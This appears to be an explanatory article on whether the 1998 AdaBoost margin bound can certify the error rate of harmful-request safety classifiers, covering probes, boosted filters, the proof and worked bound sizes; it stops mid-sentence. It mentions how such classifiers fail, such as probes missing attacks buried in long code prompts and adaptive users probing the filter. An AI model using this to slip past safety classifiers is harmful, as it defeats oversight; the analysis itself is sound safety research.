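# Margin bounds and the error rate of deployed harmful-request classifiers

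## Harmful-request classifiers and the question of their error rate

A safety classifier is a program that scores a request sent to an AI model, or the request together with the model's reply, and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. AI companies run classifiers alongside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. A classifier may have to make fine distinctions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty category that includes nerve agents. The Hacker News (2026) describes another Anthropic classifier, for cybersecurity, which stops the main model from answering individual requests to plan an attack, develop an exploit or evade a defence.

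All harmful-request classifiers make mistakes, and a company that relies on one needs to know how often. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a program trained on examples will do well on new ones, has a theorem that seems suited to this problem. Four researchers proved it in 1998 to explain the success of AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many crude rules into one accurate classifier. The theorem gives an upper limit on the classifier's error using only its training examples.

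Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November 2026. As quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the essay put general releases of new frontier models on hold until the company could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Nobody can tell whether a classifier meets that standard without knowing how often it errs on the requests users will actually send.

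### From request to block

Every safety classifier computes a score s(x) for a request x and blocks the request if s(x) reaches a threshold τ. The kinds in use differ in how they compute the score.

One kind of classifier is itself a language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on examples labelled harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A classifier about as capable as the model it guards can double the price of every exchange.

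A linear probe avoids most of that. While a language model processes a request, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages these sums over all the tokens. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Google runs more elaborate probes in its Gemini models, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They also tested using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the doubtful 8%. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

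The last kind, a boosted or linear filter on text features, needs no access to the main model's internals. A small off-the-shelf program turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and an ordinary statistical classifier takes the list as input. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used an embedding of 384 numbers and trained seven such classifiers on 26,000 prompts, including logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1, and AdaBoost with 300 rules. The fastest took under 40 milliseconds per request. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) reports its best results from a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. The 1998 theorem is about votes, so it applies most naturally to filters of this kind.

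Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Ahmed and colleagues settled on 0.25 after tests on validation data; a threshold of 0.03 would block more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and 0.50 would let more of both through. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of several error rates, in which wrongly blocking ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as letting an attack through.

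### Misses, false alarms and the distribution behind them

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a safety classifier lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The AdaBoost filter of Ahmed and colleagues had a recall of 92.5%, so it missed 7.5% of the harmful test prompts. The overall error rate is the share of all requests that the classifier either wrongly lets through or wrongly blocks, so it also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

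Fixing the classifier and its threshold also fixes the set of requests on which it is wrong, its error region. That does not yet give an error rate. The error rate is the probability that a request lands in the error region, and a probability needs a distribution, meaning a specification of how often each possible request turns up. Written out, for a classifier h and a distribution P over pairs of a request x and its correct label y,

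error rate of h under P = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

A classifier's error rate depends heavily on P, as tests by Kramár and colleagues show. Their simplest linear probe, at one fixed threshold, missed 13.69% of short attack prompts but 99.13% of attacks embedded in very long prompts full of computer code, where averaging over every token dilutes the few harmful ones. Its false alarm rate was 1.05% on ordinary coding requests and 11.41% on innocent questions about security. The probe was the same in every case, so the claim "This classifier misses 14% of attacks" is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks.

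The reference distribution D is the distribution from which the labelled examples came. The user distribution Q describes the requests a given group of users sends. Whether Q equals D is a factual question, and often the most important one for a deployed classifier.

### Samples and the generalisation gap

Nobody can inspect D directly, so developers rely on a sample from it. The theory assumes that this sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. The assumption fails if the data source drifts during collection or if the examples depend on one another, and dependence is common in real datasets. Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, turned 100 harmful instructions into 800 test prompts by translating them back and forth and swapping in synonyms. Those 800 prompts carry less information than 800 separate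 draws would, so any formula that counts them as such will understate the uncertainty.

The training sample is the set of labelled examples that developers use to build the classifier. A held-out sample is a set of labelled examples that they used neither to build the classifier nor to choose it. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation sample. Because they had used the validation sample to choose the probes, it no longer counted as held-out, and they reported results on a third set of prompts.

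A classifier's error rate is usually lower on the training sample than on new examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rate under D and the error rate on the training sample, and it can be large. Schapire and Zheng (2008), in *COS 511*, lecture notes from Princeton, describe an AdaBoost run on a letter-recognition task with 16,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. After five rounds, the classifier made no errors on the training sample but got 8.4% of the test sample wrong.

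The gap tends to widen as the learner gains more freedom to fit its examples. Learning theorists measure that freedom by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier is a straight line on a sheet of paper that labels one side harmful and the other harmless. Three points that are not in a row have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them. In two of the labellings, all three points have the same label, so a line that passes to one side of them works. In the other six, one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can always separate it from them.

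No set of four points in the plane can be split by a line in every possible way. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If three of the points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For the same kind of rule in n dimensions it is n + 1, which gives 385 for a linear filter on an embedding of 384 numbers. Such a filter can fit any labels, even random ones, on 385 suitably placed examples, so a perfect training score on them would not be evidence that it classifies new requests correctly.

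Generalisation bounds, which are theorems that limit the generalisation gap, add a complexity term to the training error. This term grows with the VC dimension and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

### Votes, margins and AdaBoost

A base classifier is a simple yes-or-no rule, such as "the request contains the word 'exploit'". A voting classifier gives each of several base classifiers a weight and decides by the weighted vote. The margin of a voting classifier on one example is the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong votes. Since the weights add up to 1, the margin lies between -1 and 1, and it is positive when the weighted vote is correct. In *Boosting the Margin*, the paper that contains the theorem, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) treat a large positive margin as a confident correct answer.

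Here is an invented filter with five base classifiers, applied to three requests.

| Base classifier: the request… | Weight | Request A (harmful) | Request B (harmful) | Request C (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains the word "exploit" | 0.30 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| contains an internet address | 0.25 | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| contains the word "undetected" | 0.20 | harmless | harmless | harmful |
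| contains a long encoded string | 0.15 | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| is shorter than 20 words | 0.10 | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| **Margin** | | 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10 | 0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20 |

The filter correctly blocks requests A and B, but B only narrowly. Two of the five rules voted to block B, and they outweighed the other three because they have the largest weights. A small shift in the weights would let B through. Request C, perhaps a student's short question about how a famous exploit went undetected for years, is a false alarm, so its margin is negative.

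In this example the filter blocks a request only when more than half the weight is against it. The same scheme allows a stricter threshold, because lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding a base classifier that always votes "harmful". Fine-tuned language models do not take such votes. Their nearest equivalent is the score distance, which is how far a score lies from the blocking threshold.

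AdaBoost is a procedure for finding the rules and their weights. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, set it out as a loop over the training sample:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Find a base classifier that does better than chance on the weighted examples, and call its weighted error ε.
3. Give that base classifier a vote of ½ ln((1 - ε)/ε), so that more accurate rules count for more.
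4. Raise the weight of the examples it got wrong, lower the weight of those it got right, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds the output is the weighted vote of all the rules found. (Dividing the votes by their total makes them add up to 1, as the margin requires.)

Suppose there are ten examples and the first rule gets three wrong. Then ε is 0.3 and the rule gets a vote of about 0.42. A rule with only one error would have got about 1.10. The update raises the weight of each of the three hard examples from 1/10 to 1/6 and lowers each of the other seven to 1/14, so the three now hold half the total weight. The misclassified examples end up with half the weight in every round, whatever the value of ε, so the rule just added does no better than a coin toss on the new weights, and the next rule has to contribute something different.

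In the letter-recognition run, AdaBoost kept adding base classifiers long after the training error had reached zero, and the test error fell from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.1% after 1,000. Training error can't explain this improvement because it was already zero. But the share of training examples with a margin of 0.5 or less fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100. The theorem builds on this observation by bounding the error rate by the share of training examples with a small margin plus a complexity term, which depends on the base classifiers' VC dimension but not on how many of them vote.

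### The argument under test

A company that hoped to certify a safety classifier with this theorem would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. **The safety classifier is a vote over a class of base classifiers of limited complexity.** This is true of an AdaBoost filter as it stands. A linear probe is a weighted sum, but of real numbers and not of yes-or-no votes, and a fine-tuned language model is further off still.
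2. **The labelled sample is i.i.d. from D.** Paraphrased duplicates already put this in doubt, as do prompts that developers select by hand.
3. **The bound is small enough to be useful.** The logic would go through without this premise, but a guarantee that the error rate is below 100% is worth nothing. Schapire and colleagues themselves called their bounds "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions". They wrote that in 1998, when training samples were smaller, so the sum is worth doing again.
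4. **Deployed requests also come from D.** In other words, Q equals D. The theorem does not supply this premise, and the people best placed to falsify it are adaptive users, who choose their next request in the light of how the classifier treated the earlier ones.

Therefore, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the deployed error rate is below the bound.

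## The margin bound and its proof

A letter-recognition experiment prompted the theorem. Schapire and colleagues used the program C4.5 to grow decision trees, which classify an image by a series of questions about its features. The images showed the 26 capital letters in 20 fonts, with random distortions. A single tree got 13.8% of the test images wrong. Bagging, which grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and takes a plain vote, got 6.6% wrong with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost's vote of 1,000 trees got 3.1% wrong.

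That vote contained more than two million tree nodes, over a hundred for every training example. A classifier with so much freedom ought to overfit, and the theory of the time pointed the same way. It treated the whole vote as one large classifier whose complexity grows with T, the number of base classifiers in it. Schapire and Zheng derive a bound of this older kind for m training examples and a finite class H of base classifiers:

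error rate ≤ training error + O( √( (T ln|H| + T ln(m/T) + ln(1/δ)) / m ) )

Here |H| is the number of base classifiers in the class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". Every round of AdaBoost adds a base classifier, so T rises and the bound gets worse. By this reasoning, the test error should eventually have risen, but it never did.

| Rounds | Training error | Test error | Share of training margins at 0.5 or less | Smallest training margin |
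|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.55 |

Most of the fall in test error came in the first 100 rounds, when the small margins also disappeared. Neither changed much after that. One run can't establish that the change in margins caused the fall, but Schapire and colleagues saw a similar correlation on other datasets, and their theorem gives a reason to expect it.

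### The statement

Let the label y be +1 for a harmful request and -1 for a harmless one, and let every base classifier output +1 or -1. The weighted vote f(x) is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by its classifier's weight. The margin on an example (x, y) is y·f(x), which is zero when the vote is tied.

Theorem 1 of the 1998 paper covers a finite class H, such as all decision trees of a given size over yes-or-no features. Take a sample S of m examples, i.i.d. from the reference distribution D, and any δ > 0. With probability at least 1 - δ over the draw of S, every weighted vote f over H satisfies, for every θ > 0,

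Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ] + O( √( ( log m · log|H| / θ² + log(1/δ) ) / m ) ).

Theorem 2 uses the VC dimension d of the base classifiers in place of their number, so it also covers infinite classes. If m ≥ d ≥ 1, then under the same conditions

Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ] + O( √( ( d log²(m/d) / θ² + log(1/δ) ) / m ) ).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] is the overall error rate under D, with ties counted as errors.
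- Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ] is the share of training examples whose margin is θ or less. With θ = 0 it would be the training error (again with ties as errors).
- θ is the cut-off between small and large margins.
- δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01.
- The O(…) expression is the complexity term. It hides a constant factor, which the proof supplies.

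Raising the cut-off θ makes the complexity term smaller but puts more training examples below θ. Because the inequality holds for every θ at once, a developer can train the filter, look at the margins and then pick the θ that gives the lowest bound.

The inequality also holds for every weighted vote at once, so it applies whether the weights come from AdaBoost, from bagging or are set by hand. The formula now contains 1/θ² in place of T, so a vote of five trees and a vote of 1,000 trees get the same bound if they have the same training margins.

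Both theorems are stated for two labels, but the letter task has 26. Schapire and colleagues prove a version for any number of labels, in which the margin is the weight of the correct label minus the largest weight of any single wrong label. The number of labels appears in the complexity term only inside a logarithm.

### The proof

A vote of 1,000 trees is complicated, so the proof approximates it with a vote of a few trees picked at random, which is simple enough to analyze with the standard tools of learning theory. If the full vote has a wide margin on most examples, the small vote will nearly always give the same answer.

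To take a poll of size N, draw N base classifiers independently, with repeats allowed, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Let g(x) be the plain average of their answers. On any request, the expected value of g(x) is f(x). Schapire's 2008 lecture on the proof lays it out as a chain of three approximations:

Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≈ Pr_D[y·g(x) ≤ θ/2] ≈ Pr_S[y·g(x) ≤ θ/2] ≈ Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ]

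The left end is the error rate the developer wants to know, and the right end is a share of training examples, which she can count.

The invented five-rule filter from the previous section shows how the margin affects the reliability of a poll that replaces the vote. Request A had a margin of 0.40, so each draw votes correctly with probability 0.70, and a poll of 100 draws fails to reach a correct majority only about twice in 100,000 polls. Request B had a margin of 0.10, so each draw votes correctly with probability 0.55, and a poll of 100 draws ties or goes wrong about 18% of the time.

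The proof makes this precise with a Chernoff bound, an upper limit on the probability that an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value. For N votes of +1 or -1, the probability of overshooting the expected value by more than θ/2 is at most exp(-Nθ²/8). Suppose the full vote is wrong on some request, so that y·f(x) ≤ 0. The poll can then have y·g(x) > θ/2 only by overshooting that much. Averaged over requests and over polls, this gives

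Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ Pr_D,g[y·g(x) ≤ θ/2] + exp(-Nθ²/8),

where the subscript g means that the poll is random too. Since θ enters as a square, a margin one quarter as large needs a poll 16 times as big to be equally reliable. This is the origin of the 1/θ² in the theorem.

**Moving from D to the sample.** If the m training examples are i.i.d. and a single poll g is fixed before they are drawn, the share of examples with y·g(x) ≤ θ/2 behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. By a second Chernoff bound, the probability that this share falls short of the true probability under D by more than ε is at most exp(-2mε²).

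Unfortunately, nobody fixed the poll in advance. The learning algorithm picked f after seeing the sample, and the polls come from f. The proof deals with this by requiring that every poll the algorithm could have led to comes out right at the same time. If there are K possibilities, the probability that at least one goes wrong is at most K times the probability for one, or K·exp(-2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

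ε = √( ln(K/δ) / (2m) ).

The bound depends on K only through its logarithm, so it can remain useful even when K is very large. For a finite class H, there are at most |H|^N polls of size N. Each poll's average can take only N + 1 values, so we need to check at most N + 1 cut-offs per poll. K is therefore at most (N + 1)·|H|^N, which depends on N and |H| but not on the number of voters in f.

An infinite class has infinitely many polls, but many of them agree on any finite set of requests. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718 and m is at least d. For example, 100 points on a sheet of paper have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but straight lines, with d = 3, can produce fewer than 750,000 of them. A poll consists of N base classifiers, so polls can produce at most (em/d)^(dN) different patterns of answers on m requests.

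To turn this count into a value of ε, Schapire and colleagues use a uniform convergence theorem by Luc Devroye. It limits the probability that any sample share in a family is far from its true value. Devroye's version counts patterns on m² points instead of m and multiplies the count by 4e⁸. Both changes loosen the bound, but they affect only the term inside the logarithm.

The proof also has to cover every poll size N, because N has not been fixed yet. It assigns polls of size N a failure probability of δ/(N(N + 1)), and these probabilities sum to δ over all N.

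**Returning to the full vote.** The remaining step uses only the training examples. If an example has a margin above θ, a poll can give it y·g(x) ≤ θ/2 only by undershooting its expected value by more than θ/2. The probability of that is again at most exp(-Nθ²/8), so

Pr_S,g[y·g(x) ≤ θ/2] ≤ Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ] + exp(-Nθ²/8).

Adding the pieces together gives an inequality with every constant in place. With probability at least 1 - δ, for every f, every θ > 0 and every N ≥ 1,

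Pr_D[y·f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ Pr_S[y·f(x) ≤ θ] + 2·exp(-Nθ²/8) + √( ( dN·ln(em²/d) + ln(4e⁸N(N + 1)²/δ) ) / (2m) ).

For a finite class, the square root becomes √( ln(N(N + 1)²·|H|^N/δ) / (2m) ).

N is not a property of the filter. Nobody ever takes the poll, and whoever computes the bound may choose N freely. A larger N makes the exponential term smaller, because bigger polls are more reliable, but makes the square root larger, because there are more possible polls. Schapire and colleagues set N to (4/θ²)·ln(m/d), rounded up. The exponential term is then at most 2√(d/m), and the square root has the order stated in Theorem 2. One of the two logarithms in log²(m/d) comes from N and the other from Sauer's lemma. (For a finite class they use ln|H| in place of d in the formula for N.)

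Later proofs give sharper bounds. *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* removes a factor of log(m/d). *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) establishes the best possible trade-off for finite classes, up to constants. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) matches a known lower bound for AdaBoost, also up to constants.

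### Why extra voters cost nothing

In a 2018 lecture, Schapire proves a similar bound with a shorter argument, which makes it easier to see why T drops out. The Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers is how closely, on average, the best classifier in the class can match labels assigned to the training examples by coin toss. It is another measure of how well the class can fit noise.

A weighted vote f's match with the random labels is a weighted average of its base classifiers' matches. An average can't exceed the largest number in it. So the best weighted vote matches random labels no better than the best single base classifier does, and voting adds no complexity by this measure.

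The complexity comes from rounding f(x) to yes or no, which makes a vote of 50.1% to 49.9% count as much as a unanimous one. Schapire's proof replaces the step at a margin of 0 with a ramp that falls linearly from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0 at a margin of θ. The ramp has a steepness of 1/θ, so it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/θ.

Neither route covers a linear probe, but Schapire and colleagues discuss a parallel result for linear classifiers. Vapnik showed that if all the data lie within a ball of radius 1, linear classifiers that keep every point at least θ from their boundary have a VC dimension of at most about 1/θ², however many dimensions the data have. Shawe-Taylor and others derived bounds from the training examples' distances to the boundary. A developer could use such a bound for a probe if she measured distances relative to the size of the ball.

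### How AdaBoost raises training margins

The margin bound is only useful when few training examples have small margins. Theorem 5 of the same paper explains why AdaBoost tends to bring this about. If the base classifiers from rounds 1 to T have weighted errors ε₁, …, ε_T, then for any θ ≥ 0 the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less is at most the product, over all rounds t, of

2·√( ε_t^(1-θ) · (1 - ε_t)^(1+θ) ).

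The proof follows the weights that AdaBoost puts on the examples. In round t, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each example by exp(-α_t·y·h_t(x)), where h_t is the new base classifier and α_t is its vote. It then divides all the weights by their total, Z_t, so that they add up to 1 again. With AdaBoost's choice of α_t, Z_t equals 2√(ε_t(1 - ε_t)), where ε_t is the weighted error of h_t. This is below 1 whenever h_t does better than chance.

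For each training example, the quantity exp(θ·Σα_t - Σα_t·y·h_t(x)) is at least 1 if the example's margin is θ or less, and positive otherwise. Its average over the sample is therefore at least the share of examples with margins of θ or less. That average equals exp(θ·Σα_t) times the product of the Z_t, because the weights in the final round add up to 1. Substituting α_t = ½ ln((1 - ε_t)/ε_t) gives the theorem.

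Suppose every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3. For θ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.956 per round. After 100 rounds, at most 1.1% of the training examples can have a margin of 0.1 or less. After 206 rounds, the limit drops below 1 in 10,000, so a training sample of 10,000 can contain no such examples. For θ = 0.2, the factor is about 0.998, and the limit is still about 9% after 1,000 rounds. For θ = 0.25, the factor exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit.

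More generally, if every weighted error is at most ½ - γ, the share of examples with a margin of θ or less shrinks to zero for every θ below γ (0.2 in the example). Better base classifiers therefore guarantee larger margins.

Assuming a constant error of 0.3 is optimistic. AdaBoost keeps shifting weight to the hard examples, so the weighted errors usually rise from round to round, possibly to one half. Schapire and colleagues left open when the errors rise slowly enough to give large margins.

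In their experiments with decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, boosting reduced the training error far below that of one stump. But it couldn't produce large margins, because stumps have high weighted errors. A rule such as "the request contains the word 'exploit'" is a stump, so a keyword filter would have small margins, which would loosen the bound despite the filter's low VC dimension.

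### Breiman's objection

Leo Breiman doubted that margins explain AdaBoost's success. As Gao and Zhou recount in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010), he designed a variant called arc-gv that maximises the minimum margin in the training sample. He also proved a bound that uses only this minimum margin, with a complexity term that shrinks roughly as (ln m)/m, faster than the √((ln m)/m) of the 1998 theorem. In his experiments, arc-gv had larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but higher test error, although it should have performed better if margins were what mattered.

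One of Breiman's results, on the "ionosphere" dataset, looked especially damaging because every training margin went up and so did the test error. Schapire and colleagues replied that the dataset's 351 examples were far too few for their bounds to apply, but conceded that such experiments "highlight the incompleteness of the theory".

In 2006 Lev Reyzin and Schapire found a flaw in the comparison. Breiman had tried to keep the base classifiers equally complex by giving all the trees the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were much deeper than AdaBoost's, and deeper trees are generally more complex. When Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with stumps, which all have two leaves, arc-gv's smallest margin was still larger than AdaBoost's, but its margins were poor overall. Gao and Zhou later proved a bound that depends on the same quantities as the 1998 theorem and is sharper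 than Breiman's.

None of this put the inequality in doubt, since its proof doesn't depend on whether margins are the best explanation for AdaBoost. But it does matter to a developer choosing between two filters, because the one with the larger training margins may well be worse if its base classifiers are more complex.

### Training margins and the cost of choosing

The theorem uses margins on the training sample, so they are not representative of the margins on new requests. AdaBoost tends to increase them, and some of the increase may come from fitting chance patterns in that sample.

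In an extreme case, adapted from an example by Schapire and colleagues, a filter has one rule for each training request. The rule matches only that request's exact text, gives it the correct label, and gives every other request the opposite label. The filter also has an "always harmful" rule for each harmful training request and an "always harmless" rule for each harmless one. All the rules have equal weight.

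On every training request, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by exactly two, so the training error is zero. On any other request, the votes tie. The filter has only memorised its examples, even though each of its rules is about as simple as a rule can be.

No choice of θ gives this filter a useful guarantee, because its margins are too small. With m training requests the filter has 2m rules, so a lead of two votes is a margin of 1/m, or 0.0001 for a sample of 10,000. If θ is 1/m or more, every training example counts as having a small margin, and the first term of the bound is 100%. If θ is below 1/m, then 1/θ² is greater than m², and the complexity term exceeds 100%.

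In less extreme cases, the complexity term allows for the same danger. It has to be large enough for every vote the algorithm could have chosen, because the sample influenced the choice. If the developer had fixed the filter before drawing the sample, only one classifier would need checking, so K would be 1. The allowance for its error rate would then be √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which does not depend on d or θ.

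## The size of the bound for a safety classifier

Suppose a company trains a boosted filter on 100,000 labelled requests, and each has a margin above 0.5. If the base classifiers are simple, the 1998 theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the filter's error rate under D is below about 42%. With ten million requests, the bound is about 6%. Later theorems give tighter bounds, but the tightest contain constants of unknown size. Filters built from simple rules also rarely reach margins of 0.5 on all their training examples.

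All of this concerns votes. The safety classifiers that Anthropic and Google have described are mostly language models and probes, which need other theorems.

### Which classifiers the theorem covers

The theorem covers random forests in which each tree casts a yes-or-no vote, as well as AdaBoost filters. Many newer boosting programs, such as XGBoost, add up real numbers instead. Schapire and colleagues sketch a more general theorem for real-valued functions, but a developer who uses it has to work out how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class.

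A developer can lower the blocking threshold by adding a rule that always votes "harmful". For the filter to block once a quarter of the original weight votes "harmful", the new rule needs a weight of 0.5, on top of the original total of 1. This adds little complexity, since one extra rule raises the VC dimension by at most 1.

Moving the threshold this way shrinks the margins of the harmless examples. Once the votes are divided by the new total of 1.5, a harmful example whose margin was μ has a margin of (μ + 0.5)/1.5, and a harmless one has (μ - 0.5)/1.5. Even if every original rule votes to let a harmless request through, its margin is only 1/3. For this filter, any cut-off θ of 1/3 or more therefore counts every harmless training example as a small-margin example, which makes the bound useless. If a developer moves the threshold the other way to block fewer harmless requests, the margins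 of the harmful examples shrink instead.

**Linear probes.** A probe that averages its scores over all tokens is a linear classifier on the averaged activations. The ramp argument from Schapire's 2018 lecture works for such classifiers too. Scale the data so that every example lies within a ball of radius 1, and let θ be a distance from the boundary, fixed in advance. The best linear classifier matches coin-toss labels on m examples with an average agreement of at most 1/√m. The ramp multiplies this by 1/θ, and the step from the sample to D doubles it, so

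error rate ≤ share of training examples within θ of the boundary or on the wrong side + 2/(θ√m) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The number of activations does not appear in the bound. With δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.1, the last two terms add up to 6.7% for 100,000 examples and 0.67% for ten million. Reducing θ to 0.01 raises these totals to 64% and 6.4%.

These numbers are better than those the 1998 theorem gives for a vote, but a distance of 0.1 may be hard to achieve. If 4,000-dimensional activation vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, a typical one would lie only about 0.016 from a boundary through the centre. A good probe finds a direction in which harmful and harmless requests lie further apart than that. The developer has to measure how much further, and every example that falls short of 0.1 counts in full in the first term. This formula does not apply to a probe with several layers,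 which is a small neural network.

Margin bounds for neural networks are as old as those for votes, and *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* covered both in 2002. The best-known modern version is in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). A network can inflate its scores by using larger weights, so the bound divides the margin by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. This measure is the product of every layer's largest stretching factor, and it can be enormous in a deep network.

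Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the weights grew so much with the size of the training sample that several norm-based bounds got worse with more data, while the test error fell. They also constructed cases in which a network generalises well but any error bound of the usual kind, which must hold for all the classifiers the training could produce, is close to 100%.

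Compression gives another way to bound the generalisation gap. If a classifier can be written in B bits, it is one of at most 2^B classifiers, so the previous section's formula for K possibilities limits the gap to √( (B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) used this idea, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi and others, 2025) extended it. Both papers bound how well a model predicts the next token of text like its training data, which is a different task from labelling requests as harmful.

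For a fine-tuned safety classifier, B only has to cover what the fine-tuning changed, as long as the original model did not depend on the labelled examples. Suppose the fine-tuning changed one million numbers and the developer stores each in 4 bits. With ten million examples, the gap could be as large as 37 percentage points, and with 100,000 examples the formula gives more than 100%. To bring the gap below 5 points with 100,000 examples, the developer would have to describe the whole change in about 700 bits, roughly what it takes to store a ninety-character sentence.

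### The 1998 bound in numbers

The calculation for a boosted filter needs a VC dimension d, and 10 is a reasonable value. Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) point out in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* that the VC dimension of decision stumps grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For an embedding with 384 features, it is at most 13. A stump on one feature can label m points in at most 2m ways, so stumps on 384 features can produce at most 768m labellings. For 14 points that is 10,752, fewer than the 16,384 possible labellings.

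This example uses d = 10, δ = 0.05, m = 100,000 and θ = 0.5, and assumes that no training margin is 0.5 or less, so the first term of the bound is zero. The proof's inequality, with all its constants, then works out as follows.

1. The poll size N is (4/0.5²)·ln(100,000/10) = 147.4, rounded up to 148.
2. The exponential term is 2·exp(-148 × 0.25/8) = 0.020.
3. Inside the square root, ln(em²/d) is 21.72, so d·N·ln(em²/d) is about 32,150. The term with δ adds only 27.
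4. Dividing by 2m = 200,000 gives 0.161, and the square root of that is 0.401.
5. The bound is 0.020 + 0.401 = 0.421, or 42.1%.

Choosing a better N hardly helps. The best value is about 119, which gives 40.8%. The next table repeats the calculation for other margins and sample sizes, using the standard N.

| All training margins above | 100,000 examples | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
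| 0.5 | 42.1% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.3 | 68.7% | 26.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | over 100% | 78.5% | 29.4% |

Even with margins above 0.5, getting the guarantee down to 1% would take roughly 600 million labelled examples.

The top row is also too favorable, because it combines the low complexity of stumps with the large margins of much bigger trees. In the letter-recognition run, all margins exceeded 0.5 after 100 rounds, but the trees had about 2,000 nodes each. A class of trees with 1,000 leaves has a VC dimension of at least 1,000. Putting d = 1,000 and the run's 16,000 examples into the two-label formula gives an error bound of more than 400%, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the experiment that inspired it.

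Stumps have the opposite problem, because many of their margins are small. In *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues boosted stumps for 500 rounds on the same letters, split into two groups of 13. About 64% of the training examples had margins below 0.078, and some were still misclassified. With θ = 0.078, the first term of the bound alone would be about 64%, although the test error was 17.4%.

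A bound of 6% may also fail to limit misses, because it applies to the overall error rate. If harmful requests make up less than 6% of D, a filter that lets everything through has an error rate below 6% but misses every harmful request. To bound the miss rate, a developer has to apply the theorem to harmful examples alone. This is valid because the theorem holds for any distribution, but m is then the number of harmful examples, and ten million of those would be very hard to collect.

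### Sharper bounds with known constants

The bound is loose partly because of how the 1998 proof handles infinite classes. Its use of Devroye's theorem and Sauer's lemma introduces a factor of ln(em²/d), which was 21.7 in the calculation above. A developer can avoid this factor by allowing only a fixed grid of cut points. Wang and colleagues did this in their experiments, with 100 possible thresholds per feature. On an embedding of 384 numbers, this gives 2 × 100 × 384 = 76,800 stumps, and the logarithm of that is 11.2. With 100,000 examples, the finite version of the 1998 theorem then guarantees an error rate below 11.2%, again if all margins exceed 0.5.

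Breiman's bound has explicit constants too. If the smallest training margin is θ, and R stands for 32·ln(2|H|)/(mθ²), the error rate is at most

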